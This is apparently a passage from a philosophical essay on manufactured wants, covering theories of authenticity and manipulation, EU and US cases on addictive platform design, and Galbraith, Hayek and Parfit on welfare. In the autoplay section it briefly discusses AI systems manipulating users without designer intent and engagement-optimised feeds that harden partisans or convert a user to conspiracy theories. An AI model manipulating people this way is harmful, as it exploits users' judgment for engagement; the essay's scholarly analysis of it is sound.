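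Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and did not think of complaining. A survey of her wants would have recorded little demand for equal pay. Nussbaum concluded that a just society should guarantee certain capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and get an education, whether or not people like Jayamma ask for them.

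Critics replied that people in Jayamma's position may understand it well. A woman who can't afford to lose her job has a good reason not to demand equal pay, and an interviewer may mistake her caution for contentment. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader kept the concept of adaptive preferences but denied that people who have them generally lack autonomy. She defined them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, form in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. This gives outsiders a reason to improve the conditions and ask people again what they want, without assuming they can't decide for themselves. Donald Bruckner went further in 2009 and argued that adapting to what is possible can be rational, as when a retired sprinter stops wanting Olympic gold.

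Relational accounts of autonomy grew partly out of such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes women who have absorbed the belief that husbands should have authority over wives, and who would still endorse it after reflection. Feminist philosophers who think these women lack autonomy conclude that autonomy depends on a person's relations with other people as well as on her state of mind. Some versions hold that good relations help cause autonomy, and others that they are part of it. Some theorists require that other people have not destroyed her self-respect or trust in her own judgment. The most demanding versions require that she formed her desires free from other people's constraints.

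On the demanding versions, it matters why Ines never got into medical school. Her indifference may be her own if she failed a fair exam, but not if the schools excluded women, even if she feels the same in both cases. Ruth's teacher constrained her, but in a way that left her better able to judge for herself. Relational theorists would probably disagree about Tom, because the platform controls what he sees but hasn't humiliated him or made him doubt his judgment.

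A drawback of these accounts is that they can favor some ways of living over others. For example, one might imply that a woman's choice to live under someone else's authority is not her own, even if she made it freely and competently. Baumann (2008) proposes judging theories of autonomy by whether they describe a condition that is worth having and can serve the purposes for which law, politics and morality use the concept. A theory that favors some ways of living is poorly suited to deciding which wants to count, since counting wants was meant to avoid such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutral tests also reply that their conditions are stricter than critics suppose. Severe oppression may prevent proper reflection altogether, in which case the resulting endorsements would already fail the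 neutral tests.

| Account | Nadia's scrolling | Tom's darts | Ines's indifference to medicine | Ruth's poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Not her own | His own | Her own | Her own |
| History | Not her own if the alienation is deep | His own if he would accept how it arose | Her own if she would accept how it arose | Her own |
| Reasons | Depends how many reasons could stop her | His own if good reasons could end it | Not her own, so far as she has misjudged medicine | Her own |
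| Relations | Her own, unless repeated failure has destroyed her self-trust | Disputed | Depends why the schools turned her away | Her own |

Under all of these accounts, Tom's want could still be his own even though a company created it to make money. Anyone who bases premise 3 on authenticity therefore has to limit it to manufactured wants that the people who have them would disown or could not reconsider. Otherwise, they have to find a fault in Tom's want that doesn't depend on whether it is his own.

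Scanlon observes that Frankfurt asked in his early articles when a person owns her desires in the way that moral appraisal requires, and was later more concerned with an ideal of psychic health. This may explain why the fit is so poor, since neither is quite what premise 3 requires. Tom may be responsible for spending his savings on darts, and psychologically healthy too, even if his spending isn't much evidence that the world needed more darts.

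### What a feed learns about its users, and what they learn from it

Brown applies this literature to recommender systems. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic than her neighbour in one respect and less in another, and he discusses two of them. Volitional alignment, an idea he takes from Frankfurt, means acting on desires one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She needs self-understanding to see that she would rather paint, and volitional alignment to quit.

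Brown argues that current feeds work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that carries little information about second-order desires. Suppose a man skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy videos like it and want more. It may have caught his eye although he considers such videos a waste of time, or he may have watched because he hated it. He may not have been watching at all, because his wife had started talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case and will probably show him similar videos. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video hardly counts as a decision. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that behaviour alone does not reveal what people prefer. Someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a treat or is ashamed of having bought another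 packet.

This describes Nadia's situation well, and experiments in which people choose to limit their own phone use suggest that many others are like her. But this doesn't show that the feed created her want to scroll, because a feed that never changed anyone's wants could still serve the ones people wish they didn't have. Brown's argument therefore supports premise 4, that the system can't tell some wants from others, more than it supports premise 3.

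Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. In an invented example, Hao is a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His feed shows him many posts for LGBTQ+ people. They make him think about a side of himself that had faded, and he decides to explore it. Something similar happened to Ellie House, a BBC journalist, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. Friends and relatives often help people understand themselves, and Brown thinks a feed can too, since it draws on behaviour that its users may never mention to anyone.

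The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Doyle gives the example of an Amazon wristband that infers its wearer's mood from her voice. In Doyle's view, a woman who says she is angry based on the band's reading has given up making up her own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House did not defer in this way, because the recommendations only prompted a question, which they answered themselves.

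But people can be wrong about why they see what they see. Hao may be shown certain posts because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large gay population. Another of Brown's characters, Farah, left a conservative Muslim family and thinks of herself as progressive. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must be behaving like one and resolves to see less of her relatives. If the system chose those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, she is fighting a tendency she never had. The choice blindness experiments suggest a further risk that Brown does not discuss. People who accepted a false record of their preferences moved towards it, so a less wary Farah might have grown more conservative because she took her feed as evidence that she already was.

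Brown concludes that feeds should let users control what they see and explain why they see it. A platform could ask people what they want from it, or let them tell a chatbot what to show. The explanation would have to be specific, because Hao couldn't learn from "users like you enjoyed this" whether he resembles those users in how he behaves or in where he lives. Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have. Control can also get in the way of self-understanding, since House might never have asked for the playlists that got her thinking. Brown suggests that a platform could point out a pattern it has noticed and ask whether the user would like more. That would help someone like House, though a platform that earns money from engagement has a reason to be selective about which patterns it points out.

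### Wants with outside causes

Neither House nor Ruth invented her interest from nothing. Nearly all of us learned what to read and eat from other people, and Hayek argued against Galbraith that we learn most of our wants this way. Bonicalzi, in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, asks whether recommendations threaten autonomy at all or are just the online equivalent of word of mouth. If a friend had taken Tom to a darts match, nobody would question whether he really likes darts.

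On each of the accounts compared here, an outside cause is not enough by itself to make a want inauthentic. On Frankfurt's account, a want's origin doesn't matter. On Christman's, wants that come from a strict upbringing can still be a person's own if the person accepts that upbringing. A want that responds to reasons may have come from a good teacher, and relational theorists think that nobody could become autonomous without other people.

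The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one dissenting view in the wider debate, an incompatibilist one. On this view, a person has no authority over any motive that events beyond her control have determined, and mind control is only a vivid example of something that happens all the time. This is little help to a defender of premise 3, which needs a difference between Ruth's love of poetry and Tom's love of darts, because if determinism is true, the view implies that neither love is under the person's authority.

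## When influencing a want is manipulation, and what the law forbids

Tom's love of darts can be entirely his own even if the platform did something wrong in giving it to him, just as a person can learn something true from a liar. So Premise 3 might depend on a fault in the influence rather than in the want. Lawmakers and courts have also mostly looked at the influence, probably because they can inspect a company's conduct more easily than a customer's desires.

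### Six ways to keep a subscriber

Suppose the service that streams Tom's tournaments wants him to go on paying. It could influence him in several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the service might do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives him a fact to weigh for himself | Tells him when the next tournament starts and what it costs |
| Persuading | Gives him reasons for a conclusion | Shows that an annual pass would save him money at his rate of viewing |
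| Nudging | Makes one option easier to pick, without removing the others or changing their prices much | Lists the annual pass first and the monthly one below it |
| Manipulating | Bypasses his judgment or exploits its weaknesses | Makes him press "No, I don't care about the players" to cancel |
| Coercing | Threatens him, so that he has no acceptable alternative | Holds back money he has already deposited until he renews |
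| Making addictive | Builds a habit he struggles to stop | Rewards him at unpredictable moments for opening the app |

The description of nudging follows Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which made the term popular. Making something addictive differs from the other categories because it concerns how repeated use affects a person's control over his behaviour, while the others concern how an influence acts on a particular decision. A product can therefore be addictive without any deception, as cigarettes are even when the packet warns the buyer. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would hate his craving just as much if nobody had deceived him.

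Philosophers disagree most about manipulation. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains why people often feel used when they find out how a company steered them. But Tom can see exactly what the cancel button is doing and may still feel too guilty to press it. Under their definition, that would count as pressure instead of manipulation.

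Robert Noggle's definition does cover the button. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argued that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they should ideally be, for example by getting the person to believe something without evidence or feel guilt without reason. The standard is the influencer's own view of what the other person should believe, want or feel. An alarm salesman who frightens his customers isn't manipulating them if he sincerely thinks everyone should be terrified of burglars, but he would be if he said the same words without believing that.

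In a third definition, from Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), a manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. On this view, a manipulator doesn't have to hide anything or want anyone to make a mistake.

### Autoplay that nobody designed to deceive

Whether a case like this one counts as manipulation depends on the definition. An engineer at a video service adds autoplay because she is tired of reaching for the remote control. The service tries it on a random half of its users, finds that they watch 8% more, and turns it on for everybody. A countdown appears before each new episode, with a button to cancel it.

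This is probably not manipulation under the hidden-influence definition, because viewers can see the countdown. They can't see the trial's results or how rarely people press the button, but if not knowing a company's test results made an influence hidden, most product design would be manipulative.

A viewer who watches a fourth episode before an early start may well be making the sort of mistake Noggle has in mind, by giving too much weight to staying on the sofa. But under his definition this isn't manipulation, because nobody was trying to get her to make that mistake.

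Klenk's definition, by contrast, counts autoplay as manipulation, because the service kept it when viewing rose and never asked whether people had any reason to watch more. But the same trial might have led the service to adopt clearer subtitles with just as little regard for viewers' reasons, and it would be odd to call subtitles manipulation. A defender could add a requirement that the method itself fail to show people reasons, but then the definition would no longer depend only on the influencer's attitude.

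Whether manipulation needs a manipulator matters even more for feeds, because training can produce a policy that no employee chose, such as hardening partisans in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Biologists call some orchids deceptive even though orchids have no intentions, because they look and smell like female wasps and so attract males that carry their pollen. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and three co-authors, takes seriously the possibility that AI systems manipulate people without their designers intending it. The paper finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, harm and covertness, so manipulation can still be defined without requiring human intent.

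Autoplay may not require going that far. The engineer had no bad motive, but after the trial the company knows that the feature keeps people watching and retains it for that reason. If the company also knows that many viewers wish they had stopped, it seems fair to hold it responsible for the influence, even though nobody planned it. A company that never checks is harder to accuse of manipulation, but it may still be careless. Most of the relevant laws address this with tests based on the effect a design had or the risks a company should have noticed.

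### What European law bans, and what it may soon ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closest to the philosophers' definitions. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

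The article combines hidden influence with impaired judgment. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, though the distortion of behaviour can be an effect rather than an aim. The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues may well have been manipulative, since most people didn't notice the steering, but getting a free book they would not otherwise have picked is hardly a significant harm.

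The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has its own ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The European Commission has instead based its addictive design cases on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that anybody was manipulated.

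On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken these rules. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system feed the urge to keep scrolling and put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission thinks TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and offered screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service. In Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

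The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. It suggests that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system less focused on engagement (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta disagrees and says the findings overlook what it has done to protect teenagers, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

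A third preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes" in TikTok's main feed, which shows people more of whatever they have interacted with, including videos about sadness or body image. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. This goes further than banning a feature, because the regulator is telling a company which evidence of people's wants it should count.

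These three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and only a final decision can bring a fine, which the Act caps at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the cap would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a decision against X. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on Meta's in December 2027, and appeals could add years.

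Morgan thinks the harm is real but the legal basis is weak. The Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, and a penalty is lawful only if the company could have foreseen what the rules required. He thinks the Commission should have published guidelines on the subject first, as it did for the protection of minors, and suspects it is really trying to get the platforms to negotiate. The Act's explanatory recitals partly weaken his argument, since they mention interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour and designs that exploit minors' weaknesses "intentionally or unintentionally". Platforms therefore had some warning about addiction in general, but hardly any about autoplay.

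The Commission proposed a more specific law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and target designs that push people into purchases they might not otherwise make. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out. The effect the law targets resembles the definition of a manufactured want, but it concerns a single purchase rather than the want behind it.

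The proposal treats addictive features differently. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that users must be able to switch off autoplay, endless content, unrelated notifications, rewards such as daily streaks, and features that simulate personal relationships if a company intends the design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it will. An authority would not have to show that the feature distorted anybody's decision. The proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", but a company's own tests could count against it. For example, the video service that measured an 8% rise in viewing would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen the increase.

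Several members of the European Parliament think an off switch is too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt, quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objects that it puts the responsibility on users even though the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user agrees to them. Changing the default could make a large difference, because the inertia that keeps people watching also keeps them from changing their settings. The proposal is not yet law, since the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

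### A verdict and a settlement in the United States

American plaintiffs have relied on older law. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley sued over harm she said social media did to her as a child. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

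KIOS describes the verdict as a finding that the companies deliberately built their apps to be addictive. WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* lists slightly narrower conclusions. Jurors decided that the companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, knew that the platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors, and failed to warn of this adequately. They also decided that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm, which does not require it to have been the main cause. Meta had blamed her turbulent home life, and according to YouTube's data, she watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

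Meta appealed the verdict in July, after the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, according to AP (2026). Google has said that it will appeal too. Lawyers chose Kaley's case from thousands as an early test, but no other case in the Los Angeles series has reached a verdict. The plaintiffs in the next cases settled or dropped their claims, most recently on 2 November. Further test trials should begin in March 2027, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026).

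A different case went to trial in August 2026, in a federal court in Oakland. In it, 29 states accused Meta of designing features to hook children, misleading the public about the harm and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The deception they alleged concerned the product's dangers. A company can hide what it knows about a feature's effects even when the feature is visibly addictive.

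Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, about a week into the trial and before the jury reached a decision, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It also covers states that had not been part of the trial. The settlement is worth about $17.1 billion over ten years, a total equal to roughly a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. About $5 billion of that depends on whether other platforms accept similar terms. Meta still denies wrongdoing, and according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*, the deal creates no legal precedent.

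The changes to the apps may matter more than the penalty. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for under-18s across Facebook and Instagram combined, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block last five unless other platforms join.

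| Law or case | What the authority or plaintiff has to show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | In force |
| Digital Services Act, TikTok | Failure to assess or reduce risks to well-being | Preliminary findings (February and November) |
| Digital Services Act, Meta | The same | Preliminary finding (July) |
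| Los Angeles, K.G.M. | Negligence that was a substantial factor in harm | Jury verdict, under appeal by Meta |
| Oakland, the states | Unlawful practices, including deception about harm | Settled without a verdict |
| Digital Fairness Act | Foreseeable compulsive or excessive use, and no way to switch the feature off | Proposal only |

### Doubts about addiction and about design

The defence in Los Angeles questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid, as FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* reports. The doubt is reasonable, since the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognizes gambling disorder but has no diagnosis of social media addiction. Researchers often measure the supposed condition with questionnaires adapted from those for other addictions, asking, for instance, whether people think about social media a lot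 or use it to forget their problems. In a satirical study published in 2020, Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded such questions to ask about spending time with friends, and the usual scoring methods classed 69% of participants as addicted to their friends.

The satire shows that these questionnaires can mistake enthusiasm for illness. Some people may still lose control of their scrolling, and experiments in which people pay or commit themselves to use their phones less are better evidence of that. Kaley's lawyers also didn't have to prove a diagnosis, only that a negligent design contributed substantially to her harm. The objection is stronger against regulators who infer compulsion from long hours or late-night use. A teenager who spends three hours a night talking to friends may be doing what she wants, and calling her an addict would make it easy to dismiss her preference.

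Critics also object that liability for design extends to editorial choices. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects a publisher's choice of what to print. Meta argues that the plaintiff's theory is a way around both protections. The Los Angeles jurors were instructed to ignore the content Kaley saw. Judge Kuhl ruled that Section 230 doesn't address design choices and that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's features "regardless of any of the content", as quoted in CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*.

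It is hard to separate a feed's design from its content completely. Few children would stay awake scrolling through material that bored them, so the scroll presumably did its harm together with the videos. Still, a court could order a platform to add a stopping point regardless of what was shown before or after it, much as a city can limit a theatre's opening hours without choosing the play. Recommender systems are a harder case, because their design consists of choosing what to show. An order to make a feed "less engagement-oriented" changes which posts people see, and the November finding against TikTok even lists the subjects that worry the Commission. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it compiles a feed, but it left open the case of algorithms that respond only to how users behave, which may describe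 much of an engagement-driven feed.

### Influence that is open, welcome and effective

None of these laws would do much about Tom. The feed showed him darts videos and he liked them. He was free to scroll past, nobody lied to him, and he has suffered no harm that a court would recognize. A warning label or an off switch would make no difference, since he'd leave the feature on.

The same goes for much of the newer advertising in chatbots. A Sponsored Agent sells openly, and open persuasion was the more effective kind in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. If the same is true of shopping, rules against concealment will not restrict the more effective method, and may even make it more respectable.

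Rules on addictive design limit how long people spend on a platform, but not what they come to want while using it. Under Meta's settlement, a fifteen-year-old can still spend two hours a day with a feed that adapts to what holds her attention. If that makes her want new clothes, her purchases will count in the shop's sales figures and in any welfare measure based on them. Even a fine for unlawful manipulation wouldn't stop the resulting sales from being counted as evidence of what people want.

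Legislators have a good reason to hold back, since banning influence that people welcome would mean deciding which wants a company may not create. They sometimes do decide this, as in the many countries that ban even truthful, plainly labelled cigarette advertising. But those countries ban it because smoking kills people, regardless of how smokers came to want cigarettes.

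## Whether satisfying a manufactured want makes anyone better off

Countries that ban cigarette advertising can justify the ban by the harm cigarettes do to smokers. Darts hasn't harmed Tom in that way, so a defender of premise 3 needs another reason to discount his want. One possible reason is that satisfying a manufactured want does a person no good, because he would have been just as well off with neither the want nor the thing that satisfies it. If so, the $20 a month Tom might pay for his streaming package is no evidence that televised darts has improved his life.

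### Galbraith's dependence effect

The best-known version of this idea comes from Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. Most Americans by then had enough to eat, yet economists still treated the production of more goods as urgent. Galbraith thought this was a mistake, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Producing more goods is urgent only if the wants they would satisfy are urgent.
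2. In a rich society, production itself creates many of those wants.
3. When production creates a want and then satisfies it, it only fills a gap that it opened.
4. So wants of this kind give no reason to produce more.

Galbraith argued that production creates wants in two ways. One man's new car makes his neighbour want one, and manufacturers also advertise, which American companies spent about $110 billion on in 1987. He compared defending production because it satisfies such wants to applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He also imagined a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

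Galbraith thought that if demons made a man wake up every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to find him some, however silly the want. He saw the case differently if the man had cultivated the demons himself and his shopping stirred them up further. Galbraith concluded only that we can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, since their welfare "may be the same".

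Galbraith argued that if advertising can arouse a want, the want can't be very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food. That seems wrong. A woman who has been short of breath for years might learn from an advertisement that inhalers exist, and few wants are more urgent than hers.

Hayek (1961), in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, replied that Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. He agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He wrote that we are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing what other people enjoy. His main example was literature. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry. If learned wants didn't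 matter, he argued, none of the arts would matter either.

Hayek's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a want is unimportant just because it was learned from someone else. Galbraith's argument can survive it, though, because his conclusion is about what a want is evidence for. A school that defended its poetry lessons only by pointing out that the pupils now want poetry would be in the position of Galbraith's onlooker. A better defence would explain what poetry does for them. Hayek's example is persuasive because most of his readers already think that novels make people's lives better. That is a judgement about what is good for people. Preference-based systems are supposed to do without such judgements, and sales records alone don't show whether a taste for Trollope is better for people than a taste for scratch cards.

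Hayek also recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. Even if they spent their money unwisely, he argued, they clearly still had important needs, so their spending doesn't prove that society had produced enough. Galbraith has no good answer to this. But the example gives some support to premise 3, since a tailor's accounts would show strong demand for coats among people who needed food.

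### Whether a feed can determine a want

Hayek's other objection was that Galbraith had blurred the difference between influencing a want and determining it. Producers all try to influence consumers, but each competes with all the others, and people learn more from the example of those around them than from any advertisement. Consumers then choose among the offers, so no producer can decide what a particular person will want. Hayek conceded that if producers could, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity".

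A personalized feed removes some of these obstacles. A housewife in 1958 saw advertisements for several brands of soap, and no soap company chose which of her neighbours she talked to. On a social media feed, one company uses software to choose which advertisers reach a user and which of their friends' posts they see, so it partly controls the influence that Hayek thought would protect consumers. The company can also test what works on each user.

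But the company that runs the feed usually doesn't make the sofas or shoes it shows. It auctions the space, so a shoe company still has to outbid its rivals every time. The seller with the most control over a want is probably the platform when it promotes its own product, more time on the feed. The same company then arouses the want and meets it, as in Galbraith's account.

People also still have lives away from the screen. Television advertising mostly has small effects on sales, and even the chatbot that steered people towards sponsored e-books influenced a single choice rather than a lasting want.

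Galbraith's argument doesn't require advertising to control wants completely, however. If an advertisement raises what someone would pay for a pair of shoes from $60 to $80, Hayek can fairly say that she had her own reasons for wanting them, but Galbraith can still say that the extra $20 is no evidence of how much she needed them. His point then applies in proportion to the advertisement's influence, just as the main argument's conclusion holds only to the extent that wants are manufactured.

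### A free drug for life

Galbraith assumed that satisfying a want achieves nothing if you created the want yourself. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case that isolates this assumption. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have a free supply for life, so you never have to wait. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

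Almost nobody would accept the injection. But on what Parfit calls a summative theory, your life goes better the more your desires are fulfilled, with each desire counted by its strength. Suppose each morning's fulfilled desire adds 10 points and your standing wish to be rid of the habit subtracts 2 points a day. Over forty years, or 14,600 mornings, the drug puts you 116,800 points ahead, so the theory implies that the injection made you better off.

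Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, though Frankfurt's test of whether a want is a person's own suggests doing something similar. Parfit shows why with the example of severe pain. Someone in agony desperately wants it to stop, but she would also rather not have that desire, since she wouldn't have it if she weren't in pain. If we ignore the desire, we have to conclude that the agony isn't bad for her.

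He prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would rather not become an addict, and if you became one you would rather stop. Those preferences determine whether the addiction makes you better off. The 14,600 morning desires aren't counted separately because you already took them into account when you formed your view of the habit.

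This is a serious problem for systems that measure success by total engagement, because measures such as total watch time are summative. Nadia wants each new video slightly more than she wants to put the phone down, so every night adds to the total, even though she thinks that, taking these nights as a whole, she would be better off asleep. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, adding up ratings also rewarded the system for converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

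A global theory gives different results in the two cases. Nadia, like Parfit's addict, rejects the habit whether or not she has it. The original Bob would object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob might be glad he became one. Parfit discusses a milder conflict, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have stayed in and only mildly glad to have gone out, then staying in gives him the better evening.

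In Bob's case, the comparison favors whoever can produce the most enthusiastic convert. In Tom's case, it requires us to know what he would have done with his weekends if the feed had never shown him darts. Darts left him worse off if he would have taken up the cello and loved it more, but better off if he would have been bored. Counting global preferences therefore gives a good reason to discount wants like Nadia's, which the people who have them reject, but not every manufactured want.

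### Desires as debts

A more radical reply to Parfit's case is that fulfilling a desire never adds anything to a life. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this antifrustrationism. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Fehige's example, in which someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Fehige thinks this clearly does Kate no favour.

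The philosopher Peter Singer compares the idea to a ledger. Creating a desire enters a debt, and fulfilling it cancels the debt, returning the account to zero. In the drug case, each morning's desire creates a debt of 10 points, which the injection cancels. The only debt left comes from the unmet wish to be free of the habit. At 2 points a day, that wish leaves you 29,200 points worse off after forty years, so antifrustrationism also implies that you should refuse.

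On this view, a furniture company that makes 100 people want a new sofa, when only 60 of them can afford one, has left the 60 no better off and has harmed the other 40. This is the strictest form of Galbraith's argument, and it is enough to defend premise 3.

This view is hard to accept, though, because if satisfied desires add nothing, a life in which every desire comes true is no better than never having been born, and a life with a single disappointment is worse. Fehige accepts this implication. The view also has an odd result for adaptive preferences. Ines stopped wanting to be a doctor after she failed to get into medical school, and according to antifrustrationism, losing that desire did her as much good as getting in would have. By the same reasoning, an employer could answer complaints about pay just as well by persuading workers not to mind as by raising it.

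Dietz places Fehige's view in a wider dispute over whether giving someone a new desire and satisfying it benefits her. Those he calls proactive think it does, while those he calls reactive think she can benefit only from satisfying desires she already has. The political philosopher Brian Barry summed up the reactive position as "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

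Most people think they do a friend a favour when they introduce her to a dish or hobby she comes to love, which supports the proactive view. That view can also explain why death is bad for a carefree teenager who has no desires about the distant future, since he would have acquired some and satisfied them. Parfit's drug and Kate's tree support the reactive view, which also fits the thought that a good life should suit the person living it. Someone who hypnotizes a man into liking whatever is in stock changes him to suit the goods instead of finding goods that suit him.

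Neither side can easily dismiss a manufactured want once somebody has it. Dietz imagines a woman hypnotized into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, a friend who then buys her the book seems to do her a kindness. So a rule that ignores all desires with the wrong kind of cause would go too far. Dietz says much the same about artificially aroused desires. The usual example in this literature is the desire for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair, aroused by an infomercial.

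Dietz then considers a rule on which the answer depends on who is asking. A desire doesn't count for someone who is deciding whether to create it, but it counts for everyone else. The hypnotist can't claim to benefit the woman by giving her the desire and then the book, but the friend can claim to benefit her by giving her the book. Dietz ultimately rejects this rule, mainly because it implies that one person's life can go well from his point of view and badly from yours, even when you both agree on all the facts. It also lets the hypnotist count the desire as a benefit in hindsight, since by then its existence no longer depends on him.

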